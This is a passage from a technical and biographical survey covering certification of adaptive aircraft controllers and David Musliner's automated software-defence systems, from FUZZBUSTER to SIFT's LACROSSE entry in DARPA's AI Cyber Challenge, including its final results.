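A learning controller that starts with the same memory and receives the same sequence of readings will normally produce the same outputs, unless its designers have added random choices. The ice example contains no randomness, but testers have to consider whole histories of readings as well as the current one, and there are far too many histories to try. A US Air Force study that Borg and colleagues also summarise describes this as state-space explosion. As a system keeps learning, one input may lead to different outputs over time, so nobody can test every decision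 it might make.

### Keeping an adaptive controller within limits

Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues presented a conference version of the report in Denver in June 2015. It dealt with uncrewed aircraft and offered strategies that "may make it possible" to overcome the challenges. Other researchers were working on the same problem, and one of their main proposals was to certify a simple program that supervises the adaptive one.

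John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, describes such a design in slides on adaptive aircraft control. In the Simplex architecture, which Rushby credits to Lui Sha, an untrusted controller flies the aircraft as long as it stays within a safe region. A monitor tracks a Lyapunov function, a number calculated from the aircraft's state that falls as the aircraft settles back towards steady flight. Engineers choose a limit below which the certified controller can always recover, and that controller takes over when the number reaches the limit. They then need to prove only that the monitor switches in time and that the certified controller can recover, not that the adaptive controller is safe.

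CIRCA divided the work similarly, but its planner generated the simple program's instructions, so a mistake in the planner's model could affect both programs.

In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, Rushby points out a weakness in the Simplex design. Adaptive control is most valuable when an aircraft is damaged, but the limit and the certified controller were designed for an undamaged one. After damage, the system would have to remove the limit so that the adaptive controller could fly freely. Rushby believes that an automatic switch for this would be impossible to certify and that pilots would never use a manual one. The method therefore suits adaptive software that improves normal flight better than software meant to save a damaged aircraft.

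Supervision of this kind does work in one related case. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have carried an automatic system for avoiding collisions with the ground since 2014. In an emergency, it takes control from the pilot, but only after the pilot would normally have acted. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) reports that the system has been credited with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft. The same paper calls run-time assurance, the general name for such supervision, the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers. However, the F-16 system contains no machine learning and supervises a human pilot, so its record of saving lives doesn't show that a regulator would accept a learning controller in the pilot's place.

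### The Honeywell and FAA study

Honeywell, Musliner's former employer, was studying the same problem. In *Regulatory Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, Wilkinson, Lynch and Bharadwaj (2013), all of Honeywell, reviewed the relevant DO-178B and DO-178C objectives and concluded that the main task is to write correct and complete high-level requirements, together with constraints on the system as a whole. The gain limit in the ice example is one such constraint. Their conclusion agrees with the NASA report's view that comprehensive requirements are the hardest challenge.

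Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016), in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, took this further for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA's Langley Research Center surveyed adaptive methods in the first phase, and Honeywell carried out the second. The researchers found that adaptive systems vary too much to say usefully whether DO-178C works for adaptive software in general, but they thought the question could be answered for a specific system. They worked out how adaptation in one example controller affected each DO-178C objective. They also proposed extra objectives for the system as a whole, because some of the evidence has to come from outside the software.

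This limits the NASA report's argument but does not refute it. Classifying algorithms shows where problems are likely, but not whether a particular design can be certified. A controller with one adjustable gain and a firm limit might meet objectives that a large neural network could not, even though both are adaptive.

The agreement between the two studies is also weaker evidence than it may seem. NASA Langley commissioned the SIFT and Rockwell Collins report and did part of the FAA study itself, so they were not fully independent. Both were also analyses on paper. Wilkinson and colleagues called their FAA study a preliminary examination and noted that adaptive systems were already in use in industrial plants and missile guidance but not in civil aviation. The FAA stated that the study was not its policy.

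### Certification in 2026

Aviation still has no settled way to certify software that keeps learning in flight. Regulators look for limits on the adaptive part and a conventional controller as backup, much as the earlier studies would suggest. Konatala, Milz and colleagues tested controllers that adapt in the air on a research aircraft in the same class as airliners (*Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws*), but a test flight requires much less evidence than approval for passenger service.

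Companies have mostly avoided the problem by training their software on the ground and freezing it before installation. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, Damush, an industry figure, says that systems that detect other aircraft "don't learn on the aircraft" and behave the same way every time. This removes the dependence on flight history that made the iced aircraft dangerous, but the requirements are still missing because the software's behaviour comes from training data. The FAA acknowledges in its *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* that existing assurance practices do not cover this kind of learning, and *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) still found DO-178C too inflexible for it. At NASA, Morris and Brat have proposed changes to two companion standards, ARP4754B and ARP4761A, which cover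 the development and safety assessment of whole aircraft systems.

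## Software that finds and repairs its own flaws, 2011 to 2026

At Honeywell, Musliner had worked on CIRCADIA, an automatic computer defence system. From 2011, he and his colleagues developed FUZZBUSTER, which repairs other programs. It looks for flaws in the programs on a computer and tries to protect those programs before an attacker can exploit the flaws. In *FUZZBUSTER*, Musliner, Rye and colleagues (2011) called this aim "adaptive immunity".

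The system relies on fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs to find ones that make it fail. The inputs may be random or deliberately malformed. *Autonomous fuzzing process under LLM supervision* (2026), by Poland's national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, uses the second kind in its definition of fuzzing. A cyber reasoning system is a program that finds and repairs vulnerabilities without human help.

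### From a crash to a repair

A crash reveals a flaw, but not which inputs trigger it. FUZZBUSTER keeps a vulnerability profile for each flaw and refines it by running more tests. Suppose a program crashes on a file name of 5,000 characters. The cause might be the length of the name or one odd character in it. If 5,000 ordinary letters also crash the program and 1,000 do not, the cause is probably the length, and the limit is somewhere in between.

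*Using Concolic Testing to Refine Vulnerability Profiles in FUZZBUSTER* (Musliner, Rye and Marble, 2012) introduced a more exact method. A concolic tester runs the program on a real input and records each condition that the input satisfies, such as "the name has at most 1,024 characters". It then reverses one condition and uses a constraint solver to find an input that fits, such as a name of 1,025 characters. When only a few values satisfy a condition, a solver can calculate one, while random fuzzing has to find one by luck. But a large program has too many paths for a concolic tester to try them all.

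FUZZBUSTER then adapts the program and runs security and functionality tests on the result. In the file-name example, the security tests would use names that used to cause the crash, and the functionality tests would use ordinary names that must still work. A filter that rejects every name over 100 characters passes the security tests but blocks some legitimate files. A corrected length check would pass both kinds of test, but it may take longer to find.

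Musliner and his co-workers compared two policies for balancing security and functionality. They showed that FUZZBUSTER could temporarily give up some of a program's functionality to make the computer safer, then restore it after finding a better adaptation. This is often sensible because losing one feature for a few hours usually does less harm than a break-in. But the measurements depend on the test cases, and an adaptation can pass every test and still leave the program vulnerable to an untested input. By contrast, CIRCA's planner could prove that its reactions prevented every failure in its model.

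### Choosing what to repair first

FUZZBUSTER may have several flaws to handle at once, and its tools differ in speed and reliability. In 2013 Musliner, Scott Friedman, Rye and Marble described the meta-control that picks the system's next task. The choice depends on the deadline for adapting a program, how useful the flaw would be to an attacker, when people will next use the program, and how well each tool is likely to perform. The meta-control is greedy, meaning it picks the task that looks best now without planning a sequence.

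An invented example shows how such a rule can work. A mail program with a serious flaw will run again in 10 minutes, and a reporting program with a minor flaw will run overnight. Protecting the mail program is worth 10 points and protecting the reporting program is worth 2. A quick repair tool takes 2 minutes and succeeds 60 per cent of the time, while a thorough one takes 20 minutes and succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Using the quick tool on the mail program earns an expected 6 points, or 3 per minute. Using it on the reporting program earns an expected 1.2 points, or 0.6 per minute. The thorough tool would finish too late to protect the mail program, so the first step is to run the quick tool on the mail program.

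A greedy rule needs little computation, which leaves more time for repairs. It can go wrong when a task is useful only for what it makes possible later. Musliner had encountered the same problem in deliberation scheduling, where the simulated aircraft had to decide which phase of a mission to plan next.

### FUZZBOMB and the patents

DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, which ran from 2014 to 2016, was a contest between cyber reasoning systems. They worked on compiled programs in a simplified operating system built for the contest. At the qualifying event on 3 June 2015, the systems had 24 hours to find and fix flaws in 131 deliberately insecure programs. *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes how its system found vulnerabilities in 65 of the programs and rewrote 94. It still came ninth, and only seven teams advanced.

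SIFT entered a system called FUZZBOMB in the challenge. In a slide for IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, SIFT's Dan Thomsen said the system manages distributed agents to test and evaluate hypotheses. SIFT was not among the seven finalists. Musliner, Friedman, Michael Boldt and three others published an account of FUZZBOMB in the *International Journal on Advances in Security* (2016).

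Musliner also worked with two of his FUZZBOMB co-authors, Friedman and Peter Keller, on a defence that doesn't depend on finding the flaw. Their patent, *Methods and systems for defending against cyber-attacks* (Friedman, Musliner and Keller, 2020), describes a "chronomorphic binary", a program whose layout in memory changes while it runs. Many attacks depend on knowing the address of a particular instruction, and they fail if the program moves the instruction before the attacker uses that address. The flaw remains, however, so an attack that is quick enough may still work.

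This patent is US 10528729. Patent Leaderboard's *David Musliner* also lists an earlier SIFT patent with the same title and inventors (US 10108798, from 2018) and one by Musliner and Keller on handling program crashes (US 11256561, from 2022). Musliner's other three patents belong to Honeywell, and one, from 2005, covers incremental verification of automata.

### OpenMIND: when the rules change

When something unexpected happens, FUZZBUSTER forms a hypothesis about the cause and tests it. OpenMIND does something similar in game worlds. Musliner, Pelican and colleagues presented it in *OpenMIND* (2021) as part of SAIL-ON, a DARPA programme on agents that already do a job well and must adapt when their world changes. They defined a novelty as a detectable, sudden and lasting change to the agent's surroundings, which could help the agent, hinder it or make no difference.

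Each trial was a series of games. In some trials, the testers introduced a novelty partway through without telling the agent, which had to report it and keep playing as well as it could. The agent started each trial with no memory of the last. The testers, who had also developed the games, had shown the research teams only a few example novelties and kept the rest secret, so the teams could not prepare an agent for a particular change.

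OpenMIND used an existing planner, Metric-FF, and adapted the model and goals it gave the planner. In Polycraft, a world where the agent gathers materials and makes things, one novelty was an axe that reduced the effort needed to break trees into logs. An agent that finds an axe can hypothesize that breaking a block with it takes less effort, and test this. If the hypothesis holds, the agent changes its model so that plans use the axe.

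A recipe for an axe was different, because making an axe took more points than it could save in a game. With invented figures, if an axe saves 6 points per log and the game needs 10 logs, it saves 60 points. If making one takes 100 points, an agent should use an axe it already has but should not make one.

Other changes needed even less understanding. If the agent repeatedly failed to break a particular block, it stopped trying. If unfamiliar objects were in the way, it could remove them and see whether its old plan worked again. In a game about launching birds at pigs, if the agent saw no pigs but the game had not ended, it would shoot at anything as a last resort.

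Results generally improved between the programme's 12th and 18th months. Musliner and colleagues concluded that very general strategies could handle novelty effectively without explaining it. They also found a weakness in the scoring, which often rewarded guessing that something had changed because the tests were weighted towards novelty. Removing a partly random novelty detector from their agent for the bird game reduced its false alarms but also lowered its score for correctly detected trials.

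### How LACROSSE works

SIFT's next system for a DARPA contest was LACROSSE, which it entered in the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC, 2023 to 2025). Musliner also co-authored the main study of that contest. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) cites FUZZBUSTER and FUZZBOMB in describing LACROSSE's fuzzing, and OpenMIND in describing its team of agents.

The challenge used real open-source software written in C and Java, and the organisers gave contestants access to large language models, which generate text and program code. Seven of the 42 entrants qualified for the final at a semifinal in August 2024. Each finalist received $2 million, according to *Winning the AIxCC Qualification Round* (2024) by Theori, another finalist.

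LACROSSE uses a task distributor written in the programming language Lisp to coordinate fuzzing, analysis and patching. According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), LACROSSE runs 300 to 500 fuzzing agents under an orchestrator called Optimus Zero. When an agent causes a crash, language models create a "vulnerability object" that describes and categorises the flaw and helps to plan a patch.

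Language models also look for flaws directly in the code. Several models cast weighted votes on each candidate flaw. Suppose, for illustration, that three models have weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. A candidate that only the first model accepts scores 0.4, and one that the other two accept scores 0.6, so two less trusted models can outvote the most trusted one. Voting helps when the models make different mistakes, but not when they all misread the code in the same way.

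LACROSSE can try to patch a candidate flaw without an input that triggers it. Five of the other finalists asked language models to write such inputs, but LACROSSE does not. A patch made without one is risky because no crash confirms that the flaw exists, so LACROSSE holds it until 30 minutes before the deadline, even though the contest gave full points for immediate submissions and only half for last-minute ones.

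LACROSSE first tries to patch a flaw with a cheap language model and moves to more expensive ones if that fails. To use invented figures again, if a cheap attempt costs $0.05 and works 60 per cent of the time, and an expensive attempt costs $1, the average cost is $0.45 per flaw instead of $1. The saving depends on recognising failed patches. LACROSSE builds the patched program, runs the project's own tests and checks that one crashing input no longer crashes it. A wrong patch that passed these checks would end the search before LACROSSE tried a better model.

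### The final of August 2025

The final lasted about 143 hours, with no human intervention. The scored part contained 48 software projects with 63 known vulnerabilities, most of which the organisers had written for the purpose. Teams earned points for inputs that triggered a flaw, for patches, for judging reports from other analysis tools, and for correctly bundling the findings about one flaw. They also lost points for inaccuracy. Zhang and colleagues give a reduction of 6 per cent when half of a team's submissions on a project are correct and 13 per cent when 40 per cent are. Both figures fit a simple formula, where r is the share of correct submissions:

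reduction = (1 − r)⁴

LACROSSE came seventh of seven. The winner, Team Atlanta's Atlantis, scored about 41 times as much, and even the sixth-placed team had 105.0 points.

| | LACROSSE | Atlantis |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that trigger a flaw | 1.5 | 79.6 |
| Patches | 4.9 | 171.0 |
| Judging other tools' reports | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| Bundles | 3.2 | 136.2 |
| Final score | 9.6 | 392.8 |
| Spending on computing and language models | $7,800 | $103,300 |

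In its postmortem, the SIFT team blamed a memory failure. The master scheduler node, which coordinated the other machines, ran out of memory and could not recover. After that, the system's only output was more than 1,200 inputs that all triggered the same known flaw. LACROSSE recognised duplicates by a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from each input. Inputs that differ by a single character have different hashes even if they cause the same crash, so this check could not have caught the repetition. The duplicates did little harm in themselves, because the rules did not count them as inaccurate.

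LACROSSE did almost nothing useful without its scheduler, the kind of single point of failure that CIRCA had been built to avoid. CIRCA's real-time subsystem could keep running a safe plan while the planner was busy.

The crash doesn't show how good LACROSSE would otherwise have been. Zhang and colleagues warn that a low score may reflect a lack of capability, an outage or a choice of strategy, and that they "cannot tell them apart". Only one of LACROSSE's three counted patches was correct, but three patches are too few to judge its patching. LACROSSE spent under 6 per cent of the $135,000 available to each team, which is consistent with an early outage but doesn't prove that the system was working well before it. All seven finalists, including LACROSSE, found at least one previously unknown flaw.

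### What decided the competition

Zhang and colleagues concluded that stability accounted for most of the gap between the scores. Atlantis scored in every phase of the final. The teams Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on but then stopped gaining points, probably because test versions of Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, took up about a terabyte of disk space.

To see how hard the problems were, the researchers ran ordinary methods on them in the laboratory. Fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63 vulnerabilities. Given an input that triggered each one, a minimal patching program repaired 31, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code repaired 33. A system that applied these methods reliably under competition conditions would have finished in the top three. LACROSSE had both fuzzing and a patching program, so it could plausibly have done much better if its scheduler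 had not failed.

Attributing the scores to stability is convenient for a team whose system crashed, and two of the study's 21 authors, Musliner and Pelican, were on that team. But they only checked the descriptions of the systems' techniques and proofread. The analysis is based on the official competition records, and 10 of the authors came from the winning team, which had little to gain from this conclusion.

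With language models, six of the systems found between 7 and 16 vulnerabilities that fuzzing alone had missed, often by reasoning about a recent change to the code or an input format that random changes would break. LACROSSE was the exception, so the final gives almost no evidence about its voting method.

The study also shows that bad repairs can pass tests. Experts read the patches that had passed every automatic test in the laboratory and rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 and 26 of the minimal program's 57. Some patches stopped an endless loop by adding an arbitrary limit instead of correcting its cause. One prevented a crash in an image library but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. FUZZBUSTER's functionality tests had the same limitation, since they could detect only damage that somebody had thought to test for.

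### Since the competition

AIxCC's online archive includes LACROSSE's code from the semifinal and the final. Chin, Kim and colleagues found that all seven finalists' systems were largely unusable outside their original teams, because each depended on cloud infrastructure that no longer exists. They moved one of these systems, Atlantis, to a framework that runs on local machines and found 10 previously unknown bugs with it.

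AI has quickly become better at finding vulnerabilities since the final. FuzzingBrain's *LLM-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patching* reports that another finalist's system found 62 new vulnerabilities in 26 open-source projects, with 36 patches accepted. By early 2026, general models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview were very good at finding and repairing flaws. Zhang and colleagues expect stronger models to allow simpler systems, but they think models will still need conventional tools to catch their mistakes.

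Their study lists Musliner at SIFT in 2026 but gives no job title. It names Musliner and Pelican as members of Team Lacrosse, but it is unclear who led the team. An organisation chart shows Mark Berman, not Musliner, as SIFT's chief executive.
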